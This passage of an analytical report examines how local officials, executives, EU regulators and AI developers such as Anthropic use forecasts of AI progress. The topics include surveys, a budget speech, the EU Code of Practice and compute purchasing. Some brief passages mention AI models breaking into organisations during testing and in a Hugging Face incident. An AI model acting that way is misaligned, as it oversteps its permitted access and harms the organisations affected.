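Officials responded quickly to the Hugging Face incident. By 3 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI published its first account, members of a House subcommittee had asked the company for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had told it to preserve its records. These first steps took little effort, but the incident gave officials a company to contact and specific questions to ask, which they don't get from an estimated one in three chance of losing control of AI within ten years.

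### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

An older survey covered officials who had much less to do with AI. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Most of the questions were about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050.

Eighty-three per cent of the officials thought AI would increase surveillance, and 48 per cent thought it would reduce the number of jobs in their area, while 17 per cent expected an increase. But 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to make any AI-related decisions in the next few years, and 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make them.

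Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent between the two surveys. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose from 35 to 55 per cent. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the surveys, in November 2022. Hatz and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the demand for regulation, although they cannot rule out other causes. If they are right, officials were responding more to a product they could try and the publicity around it than to any new forecast.

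Democratic and Republican officials agreed about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of regulatory policies. In 2023, 84 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans thought the government should regulate AI.

Even these policy preferences differ from decisions, because Hatz and colleagues asked mainly about federal policies, which local officials could support without finding money for them or answering to voters if they failed.

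### Telling people an earlier date

Surveys like these cannot show whether a different timeline would change the policies someone supports, because people who expect AGI soon may differ from others in many ways. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with an experiment on 2,440 American adults, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group received no timeline.

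Shorter AI timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job losses, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025). They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that read a forecast, they found somewhat more concern about unemployment caused by technology, but no effect on policy preferences. Of the individual forecast dates, only 2060 significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more credible than a warning of imminent disruption.

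The forecasts had little effect on when people expected jobs to disappear, so the experiment is better evidence of how hard it is to change someone's timeline than of what they would want if it did change. With about 610 people in each group, it could also have missed a difference of a few percentage points in support for a policy. The participants were members of the public, who had no budget to allocate and answered after reading one short text.

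In the 2024 wargames in RAND's review, however, players' recommendations varied with how much lead time they believed they had. One likely reason is that the players had to plan what to do next, whereas people in the experiment only had to say how much they supported a policy.

This difference matters for a policy such as retraining. Among the local officials, 76 per cent thought retraining would be beneficial. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a survey about AI's economic effects in which retraining, defined as credits of up to $25,000 a year for workers displaced by automation, came first among six policies. Because a retraining programme takes years to set up, a government that expects mass job losses in 2030 must start much earlier than one that expects them in 2060. But these studies asked whether people supported retraining and not when work on it should begin, which is the part of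 the decision that depends most on the timeline.

### What executives expect at their own firms

Executives' expectations are easier to connect to decisions, because executives help decide how many people their firms employ. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They added questions about AI to existing business surveys, three of which central banks run, so their sample is probably much more representative than the national security sample.

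The questions covered AI's effects on each executive's own firm over the past three years and the next three. More than 90 per cent of executives reported no effect on employment so far, and 89 per cent reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent and reduce employment by 0.7 per cent. That would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. American employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

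Executives therefore expected AI to have a larger effect than it already had, but still a small one. A firm that thought machines would soon do most intellectual work would probably expect to lose more than one job in 140. The average may hide a few firms that expected deep cuts, and companies can take years to adopt a new technology, but most executives seem to have been thinking about better versions of current tools.

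The executives may not disagree with the national security practitioners, whose median date for AGI is about four years after the executives' forecasts end in 2028. Executives who expected AGI after 2028 had no reason to mention it. Even three years was further ahead than they usually had to forecast for the business surveys, whose regular questions about sales and employment look only one year ahead.

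An executive who forecasts staff numbers is partly stating what they intend to do. The forecast is better evidence about future decisions than an official's date for AGI, but weaker evidence about what AI will be able to do. If enough executives expect AI to reduce employment and stop hiring as a result, employment will fall even if AI does less than they expected.

### Cutting jobs before AI can do the work

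Some companies appear to be cutting jobs before AI has delivered the expected benefits. *CFOs Plan 9x More AI Layoffs Than Last Year* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that 44 per cent of the 750 chief financial officers in a Duke University survey planned AI-related job cuts in 2026. It puts the total at about 502,000 jobs, compared with 55,000 layoffs attributed to AI in 2025. Intelligibberish is a little-known website, so these figures may be unreliable. The two totals may also not be comparable, because one is projected from companies' plans and the other seems to count past layoffs.

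Even 502,000 jobs would be only about 0.3 per cent of American employment. That is roughly consistent with the 0.7 per cent fall over three years that the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study expected. Many companies may therefore be planning small cuts.

Fortune (2026) reports that the survey's director, John Graham, said the productivity gains executives see today are more of a wish than a fact. In research by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, cited by Tom's Hardware, 53 per cent of chief executives said it was too early to judge the return on their AI investments, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. Two-thirds of companies were still mainly planning or testing their use of AI.

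Cutting jobs before knowing whether AI can do the work can make sense. Suppose a company dismisses a team that costs it 100 a year. If AI can do the team's work, the company saves 100. If it can't, the company still saves 100 in wages but loses 160 from unfinished work and spends 40 on rehiring, so it is 100 worse off. The cut is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50 per cent.

The company could instead stop replacing people who leave. If this saves 30 when AI succeeds and costs a net 10 when it fails, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. A manager who is quite doubtful that AI will succeed might therefore stop hiring but keep the existing staff.

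Either choice depends on what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. If managers planned the cuts because of what they expect from AI, then a forecast changed their decisions, which is instrumental use. But that forecast is short-range and about particular tasks, so the cuts are not evidence that anyone has acted on an AGI timeline.

### When AI is a convenient explanation

Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Weak sales or earlier overhiring reflect badly on managers, whereas a plan to replace staff with AI may impress investors. Citing AI would be symbolic use in such cases, because the forecast only justifies a decision already made. Han and Guo, in *Is AI alone driving global layoffs*, question whether AI was the main cause of the many layoffs attributed to it in 2025.

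The executives' answers to Yotzov and colleagues support this doubt. If more than nine in ten saw no effect of AI on employment at their own firms, AI is unlikely to explain most of the job cuts those firms made before 2026. AI could explain most of the cuts only if the remaining firms made most of them, which is possible if those firms are large.

Gartner, a research company, surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion and found that 80 per cent of the companies had reduced their workforce. Angelo (2026) reports that many had done so whether or not they had adopted AI, and that the companies that made cuts did not get better returns on their investment.

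But we would also expect these results if companies were cutting jobs in anticipation of AI. A company that acts on a forecast cuts staff before it uses the technology, so job cuts without adoption fit both explanations. Low returns also fit both, because a company that cuts too early will not yet have gained anything from AI.

The Duke survey is better evidence that expectations of AI affect some companies' plans, because a finance chief answering researchers' questions has less to gain from mentioning AI than a chief executive announcing layoffs to investors. But finance chiefs may still repeat their company's public explanation, and companies may not carry out the job cuts they plan.

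Changes in expectations would provide a stronger test of whether AI is the reason for job cuts. A company that is cutting jobs because of AI should mainly cut the work it expects AI to take over, and reconsider if its trials fail. If AI is an excuse, the cuts should follow sales and costs, and a disappointing trial should make little difference. The surveys that Yotzov and colleagues used could help, because they regularly collect data on firms' past and expected employment. Researchers could compare what executives expected of AI in late 2025 with how many people their firms employ in 2028.

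## How governments and regulators use AI forecasts

A politician who cites an AI forecast in a speech can choose one that suits the argument and drop it if it becomes awkward. A law or official code can instead require somebody to write a forecast at set times, whether or not the result is convenient. This gives the forecast a secure place in the decision process, which the American intelligence agencies' prediction market never had. But officials can file a required forecast and ignore it, and a speech can occasionally change a policy, so in both cases we have to ask what the government would have done without the forecast.

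### A short timeline in a budget speech

The European Commission proposes the European Union's (EU) laws and budgets, and its AI Office supervises the developers of the most capable AI models. On 20 May 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen recalled in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) that when the current budget was negotiated, officials thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said.

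Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time, and officials designed the current one in 2019 and 2020. She said it commits 90 per cent of the money from the start and sets aside less than 4 per cent for new needs. She wanted the next budget to respond faster because nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of it. She made a similar argument about storms, floods and heatwaves, which climate change will make more frequent but nobody can predict individually.

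Von der Leyen's case for an uncommitted reserve rested on the 24-year gap between the old forecast and the new one, which suggested that expectations could change completely within one budget period. The new date did not have to be right, and 2035 would have supported her argument almost as well. An uncommitted reserve is more useful to a government that does not know what is coming. If the Commission had been sure that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, it would have had a good idea what to prepare for, and could have committed money to retraining or unemployment benefits in the budget that starts in 2028.

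The old forecast fairly summarized opinion when officials designed the budget, and it matched Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for AGI. The new one was much more extreme, and earlier than even the dates in *AI 2027*, which was published the month before the speech. Approaching human reasoning is a lower standard than AGI, but von der Leyen did not explain how much lower.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to find out where the forecast came from. According to Combs, in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, the Commission disclosed statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. All three run companies that gain when governments and investors expect rapid progress. Developers' chief executives see models before the public does, so their views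 are some evidence, but officials cannot easily distinguish their knowledge from their marketing.

On 10 November 2025 the Council published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). More than 200 people had signed within a week (Shrishak and Birhane, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, 2025). The signatories wanted the Commission to examine companies' marketing claims and seek impartial scientific evidence. *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, a summary by the civil society project CADE, reports that they also said no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning.

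The scientists' objection to the Commission's sources is stronger than their claim about the data, because METR's measurements of rapid progress were empirical, even if they did not establish a one-year date. The Commission could have used such measurements, or a survey of researchers, to reach a later date that still supported its budget argument.

A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, not predicting human-level AI for the following year. "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios," the spokesperson said, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

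There is a reasonable case for this more charitable reading. Von der Leyen was describing how expectations had moved, at a conference about budgets, and she said "approach" rather than "reach". Three months earlier, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she had attributed the one-year forecast to others ("some expect"). But in May she said "we expect", and anyone who heard only the budget speech would have taken the forecast for the Commission's own. Although 2026 has arrived, nobody can score the forecast because she never defined human reasoning.

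### Would the budget have been different?

In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a budget of €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. Von der Leyen called it "more strategic, more flexible, more transparent" in her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. Each percentage point of flexibility would free €20 billion, so even a forecast with little influence on the budget could matter.

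Expectations about AGI probably had very little influence on the Commission's request for a more flexible budget, which von der Leyen could easily have made without them. Her May speech gave several other reasons for flexibility, including the pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the energy crisis and floods in Italy. Each had forced officials to search for money in a budget that was already mostly committed. Both the speech and the July statement presented flexibility as a general principle, and Euronews (2025) reported that the experience of von der Leyen's first term had strongly shaped the proposal.

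The reply to the scientists also suggests symbolic use. In November the Commission distanced itself from the date but still insisted on flexible planning, which is one of the signs of such use. There may have been some conceptual use too, since the speed of AI progress could have made officials more doubtful about seven-year plans in general. The case can't be settled completely because nobody has published a draft of the proposal from before the Commission's expectations changed.

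Critics think speculation about AGI has influenced EU policy well beyond one speech. Shrishak and Birhane point to the Commission's AI Continent plan, which describes the next generation of models as "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. This expansion would need electricity as well as money, and data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

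Data centres and power supplies take years to build, so a long-range AI forecast could be useful for this decision, as climate projections were for water infrastructure. If the Commission chose to triple capacity because it expected AGI, the forecast had a much larger effect than anything in the budget speech. But growing demand for existing AI services, or a wish to depend less on American companies, could justify the same target. Shrishak and Birhane do not show that the Commission would have set a lower target if it had expected AGI later. Another of their examples, €7 million over three years for the Commission's own generative AI tool, can be justified without an AGI forecast because the technology already exists.

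### Forecasts that developers must write

The EU's Code of Practice gives AI forecasts a more formal role. It sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Signing is voluntary, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers that do not sign must show by other suitable means that they comply.

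The Code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Developers of these models must define tiers of systemic risk, including at least one that none of their models has reached. For cyberattacks, one tier might begin when a model can usefully help a beginner, and the next when it can break into a well-defended network by itself.

The chapter asks for information about the future in several places, according to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues:

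| Provision | What it asks of the developer | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Recital (g) | Take current trends in adoption and research into account when identifying risks | Not stated |
| Measure 1.1 | Estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached | Until the next tier |
| Measure 1.3 | Check whether its safety framework suits the way it expects to develop and use its models | 12 months |
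| Measure 3.1 | Gather general information about each risk, for example by forecasting trends in computing power and algorithms | Not stated |

Measure 1.1 is the most demanding. For each risk that has tiers, developers must say when they "reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

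These estimates avoid some of the main weaknesses of AGI timelines. Developers define the tiers in advance and test their own models, so they should find out whether an estimate was right. When a model reaches one tier, its developer has to estimate the date of the next, which could gradually produce a track record. The measure also covers any model a developer has, whether or not it plans a release, so the AI Office could learn from an estimate about dangers inside the company that a test just before release would reveal too late.

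The lead time could be a few months or several years, depending on the tier. An estimate for a tier that the next model may reach resembles an operational forecast, while an estimate for a tier far beyond current models has much of the uncertainty of an AI timeline.

Developers must also describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. Comparing this description with the estimate would show whether a developer is likely to be ready in time. Suppose the safeguards for the next tier take nine months to build, and the developer estimates a 20 per cent chance of reaching the tier within nine months. Building them now costs 10, and delaying a model because they are missing would cost 80. Under the cost-loss rule, the developer should start building if the chance is above 10/80, or 12.5 per cent, so it should start now. If the developer had given only a range, such as "between six months and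 three years", neither it nor the AI Office could make this comparison.

Measure 1.1 requires the estimate but does not require the developer to start building safeguards in response. The stronger obligations depend on the developer's current assessment of its risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers may proceed only if they judge those risks acceptable, and must take corrective action if the risks are, or may imminently become, unacceptable. A forecast of a dangerous model next month could therefore trigger action, but a forecast of one in 2029 probably could not, even if the necessary safeguards take three years to prepare.

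Developers also have a good deal of control over the outcome they are forecasting. A company can delay a training run to reach a tier later, or give a very wide range to avoid being wrong. The Code allows for changes to information about future plans. An early date might attract more questions from the AI Office, so a company has a reason to be vague or to give a date late in the range it considers plausible.

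Outsiders cannot easily check whether this happens. Developers must give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks within five business days of confirming them, but the office has to keep commercial secrets confidential. Developers publish summaries only when needed to reduce risk. Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety work matched the Code, according to Daws (2026) in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. METR (2025) has published a template for a safety framework with a section on "estimated timelines to higher tiers", but it wrote the template for an imaginary company, so the section is an example of a possible answer rather than evidence of what any developer expects.

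The American prediction market failed partly because nobody was responsible for it, a problem the Code may help with. Developers must state who oversees, owns, monitors and checks each systemic risk, and give those people enough staff, money and information. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret these duties and includes a detailed checklist. A timeline estimate is more likely to influence a company's plans if the person responsible for the risk also has a budget. But the duties apply to developers, so they do not ensure that anyone at the AI Office reads the estimates and acts on them.

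### Pooling the developers' estimates

One company's estimate is little help to the AI Office in judging how soon the first dangerous model will appear anywhere. The Code lets developers use surveys and forecasts they produce together. On 27 March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, where companies that signed the Code meet the AI Office, discussed a pooled and anonymised forecast. There were doubts about how often to make one and what it would mean for compliance.

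Pooling forecasts could make developers more candid, because a company would not have to reveal its own date to competitors. But each developer defines its own tiers, so the participants would first have to agree on a common definition of what they were forecasting. They would also have to combine their forecasts in a way that suits the AI Office's decisions.

Suppose three developers put their chances of reaching a dangerous capability within a year at 10, 30 and 60 per cent. The average is 33 per cent. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them reaches it is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4), or about 75 per cent. An office that needs to be ready for the first such model should use the 75 per cent, because the average would greatly understate the chance that it will have to act within the year.

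In reality the chances are not independent, because developers use similar methods and hardware and copy each other's successes. If their progress were so closely linked that the slower ones could succeed only when the fastest did, the figure would be 60 per cent, still much higher than the average. A published distribution for when the first developer will succeed would therefore be more useful to a regulator than a consensus date.

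How often to update the forecast depends on how fast AI is changing. If METR's task time horizon keeps doubling every few months, an annual forecast could be badly out of date before the next one. More frequent forecasts would take more of the companies' time and might seem pointless if their answers hardly changed. One compromise would be a yearly forecast with an extra round after a major new model or incident.

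The Code partly addresses how joint forecasts bear on compliance. Developers' estimates *may* take these forecasts into account, so taking part is optional. Each estimate must also concern the developer's own models, so a pooled forecast could support it but not replace it.

The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision. The taskforce met again on 17 July and discussed how to monitor models after release and when developers may use "marginal-risk" clauses, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. These clauses let a developer consider advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office wanted developers to use them only in exceptional circumstances and under strict evidence and procedural requirements, as Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht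 rote Linien für riskante Modelle* also reports. CADE's summary does not mention the pooled forecast. Both safety topics concerned things that officials or developers can observe now, such as how people use a model or what a competitor has released.

### Scenarios, expert groups and a committee

Other official bodies have used AI forecasts in discussions without tying them to a particular decision. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly wealthy countries, has an expert group on AI futures that examined more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy priorities in its first year. The group's scenarios were a key input to a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group on the future of AI governance, according to the OECD (2025).

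This counts as uptake because the scenarios entered an official process. It is probably also conceptual use, since the meeting was meant to help governments think about the subject. But this evidence does not show that the scenarios changed any budget, law or other policy.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is also meant to give decision-makers a shared body of evidence. Its scenarios and forecasts draw on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. This protects the report's independence, but officials must decide how to respond to the forecasts.

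The British Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030 around the time of the country's 2023 AI safety summit, including one in which AI disappoints. Officials can look for policies that would work in several such scenarios. But if a scenario has no probability attached, a ministry cannot use it to judge whether the chance of a loss is above its threshold for spending money. Scenarios are therefore more useful for choosing between designs for a policy the ministry already wants than for deciding whether to adopt the policy.

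The American vice-president, JD Vance, said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. The scenario may have led politicians to ask different questions, but reading it or mentioning it in public is not evidence that they used it to make a specific decision.

In the United States, Congress used the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 to require the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study where advanced AI is heading, including towards AGI, and propose policy for systems more capable than today's. This makes a formal body responsible for forecasts and connects them to people with authority over a large organisation. The committee's report is due by the end of January 2027, so it is too early to judge whether its forecasts will change what the Pentagon buys, tests or prohibits. The requirement suggests that legislators considered AGI possible enough to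 prepare for, but not that they had accepted any particular date.

The EU has recently asked for expert advice on a much shorter period. Its AI Office held the first meeting of an Expert Forum on Frontier AI in April 2026, partly to assess where AI was heading. The more than 100 experts who contributed to the resulting report warned that the next one to two years could be decisive for Europe's position, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). They called computing infrastructure and energy the most urgent priorities for the next two years, and also recommended ambitious targets for 2030.

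The report feeds into the Frontier AI Initiative, an EU programme to build and gain access to advanced models. The experts' forecasts could affect how much the EU spends and how quickly, but they did not cause the initiative, which the Commission announced before the experts met. The AI Office has promised to rank the recommendations and work with others to carry them out. It would be making instrumental use of the forecasts if it brought forward a decision on computing power because the experts think 2028 would be too late.

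The advice also deserves somewhat less weight because the forum included AI developers and investors, who would benefit from more public support for their industry and lower regulatory barriers. It would help officials to know which warnings came from participants with less to gain, such as academic researchers, but the published summary does not separate their views. The report does not represent the Commission's official position.

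### Official responses to models and incidents in 2026

Governments have acted faster and more visibly on information about existing models than on forecasts. In June 2026 the American government wrote to Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic shut both models down for all customers because, it said, it would otherwise have had to verify every user's nationality, according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. Hürriyet Daily News reports that, according to Anthropic and its partners, Mythos can search large amounts of code by itself and find and combine unknown security flaws.

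It is unclear whether a particular test result prompted the letter, and the government may have had reasons besides the one it gave. But people were already using the models, and officials knew which company to contact, as they did after the Hugging Face incident.

European politicians reacted within days. The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, argued that Europe could not rely on the goodwill of partners who could cut off access to Anthropic's models. At a G7 summit on 17 June, von der Leyen called for countries to exchange information and cooperate through independent bodies that evaluate models before release. She compared this to testing planes before flying them, Reuters reported.

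Her proposal at the summit was much more specific than her use of the AI forecast a year earlier. In 2025 she used a forecast about human reasoning to support a general request for flexible spending, while in 2026 she asked for tests just before a release, when an official could still prevent harm. This fits Weiss's view that a decision is easier to settle with information when it is well defined, but two speeches by one politician are a small sample, and a call for cooperation does not itself establish a new procedure.

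On 31 July, the European Commission announced 38 additional staff for the AI Office to monitor AI companies. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) places this announcement directly after OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's announcement that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. The headline suggests that the July incidents led to the new team.

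The start of the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August explains the timing more simply. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu had already listed that date in July 2025. The office needed staff to use those powers whether or not any incidents had occurred. The incidents may have made the spending easier to defend, but there is no evidence that the Commission would have hired fewer people without them.

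The AI Office first used its new powers on 29 August, when it sent formal requests for information to developers, including some with the most advanced models. One set concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Companies can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers.

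The safety questions covered protection against physical, human and AI-related risks. A regulator that had just seen AI agents break into other companies would naturally ask about these, but the office might have asked anyway, because evaluations and security are central to the Code. Mondaq's account describes no request about when developers expected to reach their next risk tier. The office seems to have prioritized information about current models and safeguards. It has also used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to ask experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations of the riskiest models.

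The AI Office may still consider the timeline estimates, since it receives them with the developers' frameworks and may not need to request them formally. A regulator with a small new team could also sensibly begin with failures that might already be causing harm. The office's use of the estimates will be easier to judge when a developer estimates that it will soon exceed a tier. The office could then ask whether the developer's safeguards will be ready, or it could wait for the test results.

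The office was able to send its requests 27 days after its powers began because legislators had settled those powers, and companies and officials had worked out the Code, long before the July incidents. A government that started drafting a law in response to those incidents would have had no comparable power in August. The people who prepared the EU's rules probably did not need to agree on a date for AGI, because they could act on the expectation that models would become more capable and some of the risks would grow. The South Australian planners relied on a rough climate trend in the same way.

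## How AI developers use forecasts

AI developers have to make long-range forecasts. A company that wants more computing power in 2028 must order much of it by 2026 or 2027, because building a data centre and connecting it to the electricity grid takes time. But the company can test a model before deciding whether to release it. A developer may therefore risk its survival on a forecast when it buys computing power, yet wait for a test result or an accident before it changes how it trains models.

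### Ordering compute years ahead

In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how he decides how much compute to buy. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of roughly $10 billion. On that trend it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic had to choose its capacity for late 2027 long before it knew whether the trend would hold.

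Amodei could have ordered $1 trillion of compute a year to match the trend of tenfold annual revenue growth. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". The shortfall could easily be larger, since fivefold annual growth would bring revenue to only $250 billion after two years, a quarter of the annual bill. He settled on enough compute for revenue in the hundreds of billions, which allowed for strong growth but not for two more years of tenfold growth.

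Anthropic published its IPO prospectus in October 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, at $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that the company has also reserved capacity worth $125 billion to $150 billion that should become available between 2028 and 2031.

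Press reports give different totals for Anthropic's computing commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that these totals are not interchangeable, because some include spending that Anthropic may not have to make. An earlier total of $518 billion came from a confidential draft of the prospectus. Anthropic would owe about 80 per cent of that sum whether or not customers used the capacity, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026).

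The capacity that Anthropic reserved for 2028 to 2031 is better evidence of a long-range forecast than the fact that some of its commitments run to 2045. Anthropic would have little reason to reserve that capacity unless it expected much more demand than it has now. The commitments to 2045 do not show that it has a forecast for that year, because a data centre's builder may want a tenant for many years, and Anthropic may have accepted long terms to get the capacity sooner.

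### Too little compute or too much

Anthropic soon found that it had ordered too little. In CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*, Amodei said the company had planned for anything from slight growth to tenfold growth. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of eightyfold. Eightyfold growth in a year means tripling every quarter, while tenfold growth means multiplying by about 1.8 every quarter. After three months, demand was therefore about 1.7 times as high as in Anthropic's most optimistic plan, which was a serious error but much smaller than the eightfold gap between the annual rates.

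Because of the shortage, Anthropic rented a data centre from a rival, Elon Musk, Fortune (2026) reported in May. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay Musk's company SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for compute over terms extending into 2029. OpenAI has also run short of compute, and in September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because existing customers were using its new Astra model so heavily, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

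Anthropic's revenue growth slowed after the first quarter, when it was running at an eightyfold annual rate. Revenue was about $4.7 billion that quarter, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, gives a figure of $16.8 billion for the third. Revenue therefore grew 3.6 times in two quarters, compared with 3.2 times under the tenfold annual trend and almost nine times at the eightyfold rate. A manager who had ordered compute in April on the assumption of eightyfold growth would have had far too much by the autumn.

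Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of what each error costs. A developer spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models. If demand differs from the forecast, the developer cannot quickly change its total compute, so the amount left for training changes instead. The first row below is Amodei's example, and the other two apply the same ratio of revenue to compute used to serve customers.

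| Customer demand | Compute for customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion, as forecast | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

A developer that underestimates demand makes more money this year but has less compute for building next year's models. One that overestimates demand has plenty of compute for research but may run out of money. Anthropic has told investors that its profit margins may shrink if new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware).

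In Amodei's example, each dollar of compute used to serve customers brings in three dollars. If spare compute were worthless, then under the cost-loss model the developer should order another dollar's worth whenever the chance of customers needing it was above one in three. But too much unused compute can bankrupt the company. If an unused dollar of compute did five dollars of damage instead of one, the developer would gain a net two dollars if customers needed the compute and lose five if they didn't, so the threshold would rise to 5/7, or 71 per cent. Spare compute is useful for research, which lowers the threshold somewhat, but Amodei expects diminishing returns from using more of it this way.

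### Short timelines and cautious orders

Patel thought Amodei's compute orders were too small for someone with such short timelines. Amodei gave about even odds that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years, and at least 95 per cent within ten. Anthropic has described such a system as AI that can match Nobel Prize winners intellectually and do digital work as people do. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run it.

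Amodei replied that he was less sure how soon the revenue would follow. Companies have to adopt the technology, and a new drug has to go through trials and manufacturing even if AI invents it in a day. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two, or at most five.

This answer is consistent with the arithmetic of buying compute. An executive can sincerely expect AGI soon and still not order the compute to run it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that such AI exists by the end of 2027 and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that the revenue arrives within a year. The chance of both is 25 per cent, which is below even the one-in-three threshold for a company that could not go bankrupt.

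Amodei also argued that the industry was building the data-centre capacity his timeline implied. He estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this amount would roughly triple each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. His argument relied on a second forecast, because most of this capacity did not exist yet.

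Patel concluded that someone who thought AI was ten years away from generating trillions of dollars could share Amodei's worldview. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to imagine the industry's revenue not reaching trillions before 2030. Anthropic's orders do not show who is right, because its past revenue growth could have justified them even if nobody at the company had believed in AGI. Its AI timeline may have influenced how much it bought, but there is no record of what it would have ordered without one.

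Research spending depends more directly on expectations about future AI. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Spending so much on research would make little sense unless Anthropic expected much better models, though it may expect them within only a year or two.

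### Capability thresholds

Developers' safety rules depend more on what models can already do than on forecasts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could cause serious harm without stronger safeguards.

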